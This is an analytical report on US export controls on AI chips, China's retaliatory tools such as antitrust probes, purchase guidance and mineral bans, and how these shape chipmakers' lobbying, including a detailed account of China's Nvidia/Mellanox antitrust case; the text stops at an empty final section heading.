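# How Chinese retaliation shapes chipmakers' positions on US compute controls

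## Background: US chip controls, the firms they affect and China's means of reply

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. These rules, usually called compute controls, limit who may buy, rent or make such chips. Beijing has responded with antitrust cases, regulatory summonses, instructions to Chinese companies not to buy US chips, and export bans on minerals. A Chinese measure counts as retaliation if it responds to a foreign country's restriction by harming that country's firms or supplies, whether or not Beijing acknowledges the link. The affected companies, above all the US chip designer Nvidia, want to sell to Chinese customers, need Washington's permission to do so, and lobby over the terms. Rhetoric on both sides makes the effect of Beijing's measures on this lobbying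 seem easier to establish than it is.

### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers as huge quantities of text or other data run through the model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Most of these multiplications can run side by side, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Nvidia first built its graphics processors for video games, but they also suit this work, which is why data centres that train and run AI models prize them, as The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (December 2026) explains. Developers link thousands of chips together, so the speed of the memory and of the links between chips matters as well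 as the speed of the arithmetic. US export rules have at different times used all three as criteria.

Very few firms can make advanced AI chips, their memory or the equipment used to produce them. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design the chips in California but own no chip factories, so TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. All these factories depend on a few equipment makers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States build tools that lay down, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Most competitors dropped out because a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars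 and each generation of machines builds on decades of know-how.

That concentration gives Washington its leverage, because a handful of friendly governments can cut off the supply if they agree to. It also helps explain why Beijing hesitates to buy even what Washington allows. After the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that buying Nvidia's H200 chips would tie China's AI industry more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan. He added that Chinese leaders may find that harder to accept than a temporary reliance on Nvidia.

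### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number. An export may need a licence depending on the item, its destination, its user and its intended use. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. Depending on the rules, officials review the application case by case or with a presumption of denial, which usually leads to refusal. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule.

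Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with US technology or tools can need a US licence, which is how Washington controls what a Taiwanese factory ships. Exporters also need a licence to supply organisations on the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses it.

A US export licence allows a chip to be sold to China but does not ensure that it will be. The clearest case is Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the Blackwell chips that remain barred from China. In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia told investors that the licences covered "small" amounts for specific customers and that the Chinese government was restricting the sales. Each chip also had to be inspected in the United States, which made it subject to a 25% import tariff. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee records reported by The Korea Times, approvals for all US chipmakers totalled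 about 880,000 chips, including AMD's MI325X. The H200 is a permitted chip, meaning one that US rules allow China to buy, either because it was designed to comply with them or because its sale is licensed.

### The main US steps

Washington first restricted Nvidia's high-end chips in August 2022, before it had a general rule. The main steps since then are these.

| Date | Step | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
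| 7 October 2022 | First general rule | Required licences to sell China top AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips |
| 17 October 2023 | New performance thresholds | Caught the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits |
| 2 December 2024 | Memory and machines | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List |
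| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 opening | President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Required licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

The 2023 rule scores a chip by its total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A score of 4,800 or more triggers the strictest control. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400, so Nvidia could sell the H20 freely until April 2025, when officials introduced a new requirement based on the speed of its memory and connections. Up to that point, BIS would set a limit, Nvidia would design a chip to fall below it,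 and BIS would tighten the controls. The H200 opening broke this pattern by allowing sales of a chip that scores more than three times the threshold.

The 2026 rule closes a different gap. Earlier controls stopped shipments to China and to companies based there, but the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The rule applies once a data centre provides such customers with more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 H200s.

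Two further US measures were introduced in 2025, though neither had much direct effect. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide, tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally withdrew it only in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Washington suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea. The two governments have since extended the truce. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* called the suspension a change from past practice because it made a published BIS rule that was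 not specific to China a concession in trade negotiations.

### China's agencies and their legal powers

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the country's export controls and announces most countermeasures. The Export Control Law of 2020 lets the ministry require licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, and allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls in ways that harm China. MOFCOM also lists foreign organisations to which Chinese suppliers may not send dual-use goods.

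MOFCOM can also put a firm on its Unreliable Entity List, bar it from trading with China or investing there, and restrict its staff from entering the country. Beijing had listed more than 70 organisations by autumn 2025, and Morrison Foerster noted that it was using the list more often that year. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 targets people and organisations that help make or carry out foreign measures Beijing considers discriminatory. Under it, the government can freeze their assets in China, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. A Chinese company can also sue a firm that carries out such a measure against it.

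The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law and can fine a company that abuses a dominant position up to 10% of the previous year's sales. It also reviews mergers between foreign companies if they sell enough in China, and it can attach conditions that last for years after the deal closes. Those conditions can conflict with US law. According to a digest of Nvidia's annual report by Game Industry Library (2026), SAMR preliminarily found that Nvidia had breached the terms on which China approved its purchase of the networking firm Mellanox by selling Chinese customers the degraded products that US controls required.

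The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, it can summon a company over a suspected security risk and review products that operators of critical infrastructure want to buy. An adverse review can shut a supplier out of telecoms, finance and transport.

China can take some of the most damaging measures without using any of these laws. One is purchase guidance, in which officials advise or instruct Chinese firms not to buy a foreign product. Officials often don't publish this guidance, so the foreign seller has no decision to appeal and may learn of it only when orders stop.

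Beijing kept adding to this stock during the truce. The Reuters article *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (Chu, 2026) lists the additions, several of which bear directly on chip firms. On 5 November 2025, days after Busan, China issued guidance that new data-centre projects with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. On 30 December it required chipmakers to use at least 50% Chinese equipment when they add capacity, which threatens the equipment makers as the data-centre guidance threatens Nvidia and AMD. State Council regulations of 7 April 2026 let the authorities investigate and act against foreign countries, companies and international organisations whose "discriminatory measures" undermine Chinese supply chains. A second set, of 13 April, authorises countermeasures against states that exercise "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", and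 the state news agency Xinhua named the spillover of export controls as a possible target.

The April regulations look like a reply to the foreign direct product rule. A Dutch or Korean supplier that drops a Chinese customer because of a US rule could now face an investigation in China. Other items on Chu's list, such as the January 2026 limits on exports of heavy rare earths and magnets to Japanese companies, concern other disputes, but they show how readily Beijing now restricts supplies to put pressure on other countries.

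### What the firms earn in China

Nvidia's filings give the best-documented revenue series. The first row below comes from a filing reproduced in the CapEdge filings database and covers a period mostly before the controls. The annual rows come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and the last row comes from its July 2026 quarterly report. The first row is only a rough baseline because it counts revenue by the customer's billing address, while the later rows use the location of the customer's headquarters.

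| Period | China, including Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine months to 30 October 2022 | $4.8 billion | $20.9 billion | 23% |
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to 26 July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

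Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the year to January 2025, while the controls were fully in force, because it had a chip it was allowed to sell in China. China's share of Nvidia's revenue then halved, mostly because sales grew elsewhere. If Chinese revenue had held at $25 billion, the share would still have dropped to about 11%.

The totals are also an imprecise measure of the sales the controls affect, because they include gaming chips and count a sale to a Chinese-headquartered buyer as Chinese wherever the goods end up. The effect is clearer in sales of data-centre chips. In February 2024, Fortune's *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'* (Lim, 2024) reported how far China's share of Nvidia's data-centre business had fallen after the October 2023 rule. Sales recovered with the H20, and in the quarter to April 2025 Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of data-centre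 chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200. A year later, it reported no such shipments. In the following quarter they made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $900 million, while total revenue from Chinese customers was $7.9 billion. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), so its arguments about China now mainly concern sales it might make in the future.

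The equipment makers still have Chinese revenue to lose, whereas Nvidia has already lost most of its own. In 2024 China was the largest single market for ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up on machines that the rules still allowed.

### How firms lobby, and what the record shows

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that lobby the US government, and the lobbying firms they hire, file a report every quarter. Each report gives the sum spent to the nearest $10,000, the issues, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Filers do not have to name the officials they met, disclose what the company asked for, or divide the money between issues. A company that lists "export controls" may want the rules loosened or may want them extended to its foreign rivals. Employees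 who spend less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying need not register, which will exempt most chief executives.

Companies also work through trade associations, chiefly the Semiconductor Industry Association for chip firms and SEMI for equipment makers. An association reports its own spending, and its public position reflects what its members can agree on, so that position reveals little about which member pressed for what.

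Written comments on rules reveal more, because a company has to make its argument under its own name, although it can ask BIS to keep commercial details confidential. BIS is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster advised data-centre operators, chip designers and factories to consider raising concerns in comments, directly with the agency, or through associations.

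Direct access to leaders leaves the least public record. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is among the most prominent critics of the controls, and The Korea Times reported that Trump helped him return to his post in late November 2026, after Huang had resigned earlier that month. What the two men say about chips in private becomes public only if one of them repeats it. Such access matters more when decisions are made above the agency nominally responsible for them. When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule, it unusually stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a company that wanted to change it had reason to lobby beyond BIS.

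Lobbying records are even sparser outside the United States. Japan and South Korea have no lobbying register. The European Union has one, but it covers contact with EU institutions, not with the Dutch government, which decides on ASML's export licences.

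## How a Chinese countermeasure changes what a firm lobbies for

Lobbying filings seldom show what a company asked for, so it helps to work out what it would want before looking at what it did. If Beijing punishes a chipmaker over a US export control, the firm will respond with a request to Washington only if the punishment hurts it, it concludes that a different US policy would reduce the harm, and it is willing to say so.

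### From the countermeasure to the request

China can reduce a firm's sales by telling Chinese customers not to buy from it. It can also make the firm's inputs more expensive by restricting a mineral used in them, even if the firm sells nothing in China and buys the mineral through two intermediaries. Legal risk is harder to estimate, because an open antitrust case or a lawsuit in a Chinese court may end without consequences for the firm.

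For retaliation to shape a firm's lobbying, the cost has to change what the firm wants from its own government. A chipmaker that loses a tenth of its sales could ask Washington to withdraw the control that provoked Beijing, trade it away in negotiations, or grant a licence that saves some of the business. It could also ask for a subsidy, which would leave the control in place, or ask Washington to hit back, which might mean more controls. A firm can therefore suffer badly from retaliation and complain loudly about it without ever asking for looser rules.

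If Beijing has already imposed a penalty and will never lift it, the firm has nothing to bargain for. Medeiros and Polk (2025), in *China's New Economic Weapons*, built a database of the legal and regulatory measures China has developed and used since 2018, and found that Beijing often acts in stages. It opens an investigation, asks for "consultations", lists the firm, and may announce only later what the listing means. They think Beijing does this to control escalation and leave room for negotiation. The delay also means that most of the firm's loss has yet to happen, so lobbying might still prevent it.

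### Where the chain can break

Many Chinese measures do almost no harm to the firms they target. Medeiros and Polk counted 38 designations on the Unreliable Entity List by March 2025, 95% of them of US firms involved in defence trade with Taiwan. These firms either did no business in mainland China or had parent companies that could keep trading there, as Boeing's civilian airline business did. Such a listing signals Beijing's displeasure with Washington but gives the company no reason to lobby about chips. Medeiros and Polk argue that Beijing does use export controls and government reviews to deny firms supplies or customers.

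A costly measure may also have little to do with the US rule that seems to have provoked it. Farrell and Newman (*Weaponized Interdependence*, 2019) pointed out that Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers altogether after Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers. A government that wants its industry to stop depending on foreign chips has a reason to limit purchases whatever Washington does next. If that is the motive, a firm that persuades Washington to relax a control gets nothing back in China. The firm usually can't tell which motive it faces, particularly when Beijing denies any link to the US rule, so it has to guess when deciding what to lobby for.

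Beijing may sometimes be punishing a firm for its own lobbying. The memory maker Micron had pressed the US government to investigate the theft of trade secrets by the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, years before China's internet regulator reviewed Micron's products. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, had reportedly lobbied to shut Chinese rivals out of parts of the US market before Beijing listed it. Medeiros and Polk mention both histories but offer no direct evidence that this lobbying determined Beijing's choice of targets. Other companies could still conclude that they should stop campaigning against Chinese competitors. This effect of retaliation would appear in the filings as an absence of lobbying on the subject.

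A firm that knows what it wants may also stay silent because it thinks asking would hurt it. *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) argues that large global companies have put up little resistance to rules that hurt them because politicians have "securitized" the rules, meaning that they have persuaded people to see them as essential to national security. A firm that opposes such a rule risks its credibility with officials and its reputation with the public, who may think it unpatriotic. Even an accurate account of its losses can backfire, because telling Congress how much it stands to lose in China also reveals how much it depends on China.

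She expects firms in this position to withdraw from public argument, work through trade associations, and concentrate on the technical details of draft rules. She expects them to do the least when they also can't tell what the rule will cost them, because an association's members then struggle to agree on a position.

Her case is a 2018 law that widened the US government's power to review foreign investment on security grounds. Lobbying related to the law came to about $582 million from 2017 to 2020, compared with $1.2 billion for President Trump's tariffs in the same years and $3.3 billion for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement. Associations accounted for 61% of the lobbying on the investment law. The semiconductor industry did not comment on the rules that followed. Robert Pittenger, who sponsored the bill in the House, said that certain American companies had to decide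 whether they cared about America's security or China's.

This fits the theory only loosely. The totals probably include money spent on other issues, and the associations' share was almost as high for the tariffs, at 57%. Bauerle Danzman offers the case as an illustration, not a test. It bears directly on chips because industry groups got reviews of outbound investment removed from the bill only by accepting stronger export controls instead. They preferred the Commerce Department, where they had better connections.

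### A sale that needs two governments' consent

A small model helps illustrate how much Beijing's decisions should matter to a firm that lobbies Washington. Its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

Let R be the sales a firm could make in China if both governments allowed them, and m the share of those sales that it would keep as profit. Let a be the chance that Washington allows the sales and b the chance that Beijing does. The firm's expected profit is then

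a · b · m · R.

Lobbying that raises the chance that Washington says yes by Δa is worth Δa · b · m · R. Suppose R is $20 billion, m is 0.5 and lobbying raises a by 0.2. If b is 0.8, the lobbying is worth $1.6 billion. If Beijing has told its companies not to buy and b is 0.1, the same lobbying is worth $0.2 billion, even though the firm's product, arguments and influence in Washington are the same.

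Likewise, raising b by Δb is worth Δb · a · m · R, so a firm gains more from lobbying Beijing when Washington is likely to consent. A company that has just won a US licence therefore has more reason than before to send its chief executive to China.

Even $0.2 billion is far more than lobbying costs. The 242 organisations that lobbied on the 2018 investment law reported spending about $2.4 million each on lobbying over four years, and some of that may have gone on other issues. If the firm had only money to consider, it should lobby Washington in both cases. But lobbying also risks the credibility that Bauerle Danzman describes, and a chief executive can ask a president for only so many favours. If the firm values that credibility and the favour at $0.5 billion, it will ask for the licence when b is 0.8 and save its influence for something else when b is 0.1. A Chinese purchase ban is therefore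 more likely to move export licences down a firm's list of requests than to remove them from it.

R should include only sales that the firm could not make to other buyers. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), a survey of how economists can model such pressure, explains that a threat not to buy works when the seller has few other buyers. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas hurt less than they might have because China and India kept buying. A chip designer with more orders than it can fill is similarly protected, since it can sell the chips that China refuses to someone else. If three-quarters of the chips would find other buyers at the same margin, R falls from $20 billion to $5 billion, and the value of the lobbying falls from $1.6 billion to $0.4 billion.

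The model also treats a and b as separate, and they may not be. Washington might attach a condition to its licence that Beijing dislikes, such as a tracking requirement. Suppose the condition cuts b from 0.8 to 0.1 while a is 0.5. Removing it would be worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $3.5 billion, which is more than twice the value of lobbying for the licence. A sensible firm would then focus its lobbying on removing the condition. Similarly, if Beijing would buy a better chip than the one Washington has offered, the firm has a reason to ask Washington to license the better chip.

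### Threats against products the control does not cover

So far the firm cares about a US control because it covers something the firm sells. Retaliation gives the firm a second reason to care. If a new control raises by q the chance that Beijing will punish the firm, and the punishment would cost the firm L, then stopping the control is worth q · L to the firm, even if the control covers none of its products. With q at 0.3 and L at $4 billion, that comes to $1.2 billion.

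Lobbying is rarely certain to stop a control. If it reduces the chance of the control by 0.2, as in the licence example, it is worth $0.24 billion, slightly more than the firm would gain by seeking a licence for chips that Beijing has almost shut out of its market.

Firms have reason to set q above zero. *China's Long Economic War* (Liu 2025) lists several Chinese responses that hurt people far from the original dispute. Beijing answered the US chip restrictions of December 2024 by banning exports of several metals to the United States. After Trump threatened large tariffs in April 2025, it restricted seven rare-earth minerals, and in May it stopped buying American soybeans. Only the metals ban answered a chip control, but the sequence shows that Beijing is willing to target sectors other than the one in dispute.

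A database of Chinese actions isn't enough to estimate q, the chance that Beijing retaliates against a given US control, because it counts the controls Beijing answered but not those it let pass. A firm therefore has to guess, and a threat that Beijing never carries out may raise the firm's guess as much as one it carries out.

### Three predictions

The model implies that Chinese purchase limits should weaken a firm's motive to seek US permission to sell, unless it expects Beijing to reopen the market. Suppose that b is 0.1 this year, that it has an even chance of returning to 0.8 next year and otherwise stays there, and that permission won now will last. Ignoring discounting, the lobbying is worth $0.2 billion this year and an expected $0.9 billion next year. A firm with that expectation will keep lobbying during a purchase ban so that it has a licence if the market reopens. This makes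 the prediction hard to test, because a firm that keeps lobbying may be ignoring Beijing's limits or may expect them to end. Telling these apart requires separate evidence of what the firm expects, such as the forecasts it gives investors.

Threats should also give firms that the control does not affect a reason to lobby. A carmaker that needs Chinese magnets has no stake in who buys AI chips until Beijing ties magnet exports to chip controls. How strongly such firms respond should depend on how the threatened loss is spread. Tariffs spread losses widely, as Medeiros and Polk observe, while China's newer measures concentrate them on a few large companies. When thousands of firms each face a small loss, each can leave the lobbying to the others, but a company that expects to lose $1.2 billion has enough reason to lobby on its own.

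Bauerle Danzman's argument suggests the opposite. She expects companies to do least when they cannot estimate their losses and politicians call the rule a security matter, and a vague threat over chip controls meets both conditions. Newly recruited firms will probably work through associations and ask for something unobjectionable, such as stable trade relations, without naming the chip rule that put them at risk.

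The last prediction is that a firm shut out of China for good will support any control that benefits it, provided it has no other Chinese business or supplies to lose. Both b and L are then close to zero, so the firm has no reason in the model to oppose controls. The benefit might come from denying a Chinese rival the tools to compete in other countries, or from earning goodwill in Washington. By contrast, a firm with US permission to sell and a b of 0.8 would lose $8 billion in expected profit from a control that ended its Chinese sales, so it would support the control only if the benefit exceeded that.

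A firm that has lost the Chinese market may still oppose controls, for instance because it fears they will speed up Chinese development of rival products. If it supports controls, it may have done so all along. Before Beijing acted against Micron and Illumina, both were seeking restrictions on Chinese competitors, so their later positions can't be attributed to retaliation alone.

If the prediction is right, Beijing has a reason not to expel a company completely, because it would lose its influence over that company's lobbying. Repeated threats can also weaken that influence. Clayton and colleagues show that targets who expect pressure rearrange their business in advance, which reduces the damage when it comes. The benefit can be large for mineral supplies. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, estimate that a country's power over others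 rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input, so modest diversification greatly reduces that power. In the example above, a second supplier that cut L from $4 billion to $1 billion would reduce the expected loss from $1.2 billion to $0.3 billion. The firm might then do better to ask Washington to help pay for a mine than to lobby on chip controls.

### The theory of coercion through firms

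Political scientists explained how states use private companies against one another before anyone modelled it with equations. Farrell and Newman observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where others already are. Most hubs are private businesses, and a state with legal authority over them can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the system banks use to send payment messages.

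Control of a chokepoint differs from the power that comes from having a large market or from supplying a particular good that another country depends on. Chinese purchase limits rest on the size of the Chinese market. US control over chipmaking machines is closer to a chokepoint, and China's hold over some minerals has elements of both dependence and a chokepoint. This matters for lobbying because firms can often replace a lost customer eventually, but have great trouble working around a chokepoint.

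Farrell and Newman say less about how firms respond. They note that companies may leave a network when the burden of state control outweighs the network's benefits, and that a state's ability to resist coercion depends partly on its independence from businesses that want to keep trading. Bauerle Danzman objects that their approach takes a state's domestic institutions as given and so cannot explain why firms fail to change the rules. Medeiros and Polk describe China's legal tools and how it tends to use them. They argue that Beijing wants to hurt a few prominent US firms to change how far US policymakers will go, but they do not trace what those firms then asked Washington to do.

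*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a powerful country's choice between threatening foreign firms and threatening their government. The country sells an input abroad and wants foreign firms to stop using a rival's input, which works better the more firms use it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an industry earns $10 billion from the rival's input and $6 billion from the powerful country's, and a firm that kept using the rival's input after all the others had dropped it would earn half as much from it as before. If the powerful country threatens to cut off each firm individually, the firms give in, because each compares its share of $5 billion with its share of $6 billion. If it threatens their government instead, the government refuses, because it can keep the whole industry together and so compares $10 billion with $6 billion.

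The government is more likely to give in if the threat covers other industries too. If a second industry earns $8 billion from the powerful country's input, refusing would cost $14 billion, and the government gives in, even though that industry never used the rival's input and has no part in the dispute. This is the same mechanism as the q · L term, seen from the side of the country making the threat. It also explains why Beijing might respond to a chip control by restricting something unrelated to chips.

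The model differs from the chip case in two ways. Its firms give in by changing their own conduct, but no chipmaker can repeal a US export control. Its government adds up its industries' losses, whereas real governments learn about those losses largely from the firms that suffer them, and some firms are much better at being heard. Clayton and colleagues leave lobbying out and suggest it for later work. An earlier paper by the same three, *The Political Economy of Geoeconomic Power* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), examines the related problem of how domestic politics affects a government's ability to exert pressure abroad. Washington has that problem too, since its controls reduce its own firms' sales before Beijing does anything.

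*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) models how outside pressure passes through a country's internal politics to a policy decision, and how the route changes once the country reacts. It adopts the political scientist David Baldwin's principle that one should judge economic pressure against what would have happened without it, since full compliance almost never occurs. In the example above, a chipmaker that expects Beijing to welcome its chips already has a $1.6 billion reason to lobby for permission, so by this standard its opposition to a control on its own products is not evidence that retaliation has influenced it.

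## Antitrust cases and security reviews against named chip firms

Since 2023, Chinese authorities have opened cases against Micron, Nvidia, Qualcomm and several makers of analog chips, and a body close to the internet regulator has called for one against Intel. The longest-running is the antitrust case against Nvidia, which SAMR opened in December 2024 and has not yet decided.

### How an open case works as leverage

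SAMR can start an antitrust case by posting a notice, without a court's permission. The Anti-Monopoly Law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation into a company's conduct. The agency can leave a case idle for months, announce a preliminary finding when it wants to raise the pressure, or drop it. The law also lets the agency suspend an investigation if the company promises to change its behaviour, and resume it if the company breaks the promise.

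A decided case gives China much less leverage in negotiations than an open one. In 2013 China began an antitrust investigation of Qualcomm, the US designer of phone chips. The investigation ended with a $975 million fine (DW, *中国对英伟达展开反垄断调查*, 2024) and changes to Qualcomm's patent licences in China. Once Qualcomm had paid, Beijing had no concession left to offer or withhold in that case.

An investigation can also lower a company's market value before any ruling. Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5% on the day SAMR announced its probe, erasing some $89 billion of market value (Lim 2024, *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’*). Huanqiu, a Chinese state-run news site, relayed an estimate that the fine could reach $1 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors seem to have feared something bigger than a fine, such as limits on what Nvidia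 could sell. When SAMR published its preliminary finding nine months later, the shares fell only slightly, according to Fortune.

### The conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox

In March 2019 Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. The deal needed approval from SAMR, China's antitrust regulator. By SAMR's figures, Nvidia held 95 to 100% of the Chinese market for graphics processors used as accelerators, and Mellanox held 80 to 85% of the Chinese market for specialised equipment that links servers. The law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) explains that SAMR worried the merged company would use its strength in one product to force customers to buy the other, although SAMR did not see the two companies as competitors.

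The review took 362 days. The companies notified SAMR in April 2019, but the agency did not accept the filing until August. Chinese law then allowed at most 180 days from acceptance. In February 2020, just before that period ended, the companies withdrew and resubmitted the filing, which restarted the 180 days. SAMR approved the deal on 16 April 2020, six days after Nvidia submitted its final offer.

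SAMR attached seven conditions and kept two of them secret, which Akin Gump said neither it nor its predecessor had ever done. The five public ones required the merged company to:

- sell its products without tying one to another;
- keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
- keep its products compatible with those of rivals;
- keep Mellanox's communication software open source;
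- protect rivals' confidential information, partly by separating the staff who work on processors from those who work on networking.

A clause in the supply condition let customers stockpile the products for up to a year. Akin Gump had not seen SAMR impose such a clause before, and believed the regulator wanted to protect Chinese buyers if Washington later tightened its export rules. If so, SAMR foresaw in 2020 the conflict it would later investigate. Nvidia could ask for the conditions to be removed only after six years.

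### From the probe to the preliminary finding

Beijing first answered the US controls of 2 December 2024 with its metals ban, and state-backed industry associations urged their members to buy Chinese chips. On 9 December SAMR announced an investigation of Nvidia for suspected violations of the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 Mellanox decision, according to Global Times' *China’s top market regulator launches probe into Nvidia* (2024). Linghao Bao, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, told Lim that Beijing was building leverage before Donald Trump returned to the White House.

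Nvidia answered politely. It said that it honoured its commitments everywhere it did business and would gladly answer regulators' questions.

SAMR then published nothing about the case for nine months. On 15 September 2025, as US and Chinese officials began a second day of trade talks in Madrid, it announced in a single sentence that its preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia violated the antimonopoly law and the 2020 decision, and that it would investigate further. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese notice, called it a surprise. The tariff truce then in force was due to expire in November, and Washington had just added two more Chinese companies to the Entity List. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* noted that SAMR did not specify which conditions Nvidia had breached.

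### How large a fine could be

China's market regulator, SAMR, can fine a company 1% to 10% of its previous year's sales for abusing a dominant position, and up to 10% for carrying out an unlawful merger that harms competition. In "particularly serious" cases it may multiply the fine by two to five. Fortune gave a range of 1% to 5%, but the law and other reports put the ceiling at 10%.

The size of a fine depends on which sales count. The authorities used Qualcomm's Chinese sales in 2013, the year they began that investigation. The same approach would roughly point to Nvidia's financial year to January 2025. An AI-generated digest in Caixin's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) instead uses an earlier year, when sales were much smaller. Nvidia's Chinese sales for the year to January 2025 were about $17 billion, according to the Financial Times as relayed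 by Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, or $25 billion counting customers by headquarters location.

| Sales used as the base | Chinese sales | 1% | 10% | 10%, multiplied by five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.58 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Year to January 2025, narrower count | $17 billion | $0.17 billion | $1.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
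| Year to January 2025, by headquarters | $25.0 billion | $0.25 billion | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Year to January 2026, by headquarters | $19.7 billion | $0.20 billion | $2.0 billion | $9.9 billion |

Nvidia reported adjusted net income of $54 billion for the quarter to July 2026, or nearly $600 million a day. An ordinary fine of $1.7 billion would cost it about three days' profit, and the largest figure in the table would cost it about three weeks' profit. Neither would give Nvidia a strong reason to change what it asks of Washington.

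SAMR's power to restrict the business matters more. Possible remedies include limits on a company's operations and forced divestitures, according to JURIST. An order against Nvidia's networking business, for example, could put at risk part of the company's remaining $7.9 billion in quarterly Chinese sales.

### Why Nvidia may be unable to obey both governments

Nvidia blames the alleged breach on US export controls, which oblige it to sell weaker chips in China than elsewhere. The Chinese site Huanqiu had also tied the alleged breach to the controls in December 2024, arguing that Nvidia had promised to keep supplying China and then used the controls as grounds for withholding its best processors and selling cut-down ones.

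If SAMR's case rests only on Nvidia's chip sales to China, no choice open to the company would have satisfied both governments. From August 2022, Nvidia needed a US licence to send Chinese customers its A100 and H100 chips, so shipping them without one would have broken US law. Nvidia instead sold those customers a weaker chip, which SAMR can call discrimination. Selling them nothing would have broken its promise to continue supplying them.

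Washington could end the conflict by licensing Nvidia's full range of products. Licensing only the H200 would not be enough, because buyers elsewhere can get the newer Blackwell chips. SAMR could also end it by accepting that "fair" terms mean the best chips Nvidia may lawfully sell. Nvidia's two duties are incompatible only under the reading SAMR appears to have chosen.

This reading ties the case unusually closely to US policy. Unlike a company accused of fixing prices, which can stop doing so, Nvidia could cure this breach only if Washington relaxed its controls much further than it has. Nvidia can therefore argue in Washington that the controls expose US firms to punishment abroad. While Beijing discourages purchases of permitted chips, however, the case adds much less to what Nvidia could gain by winning that argument.

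### Where the Nvidia case stands

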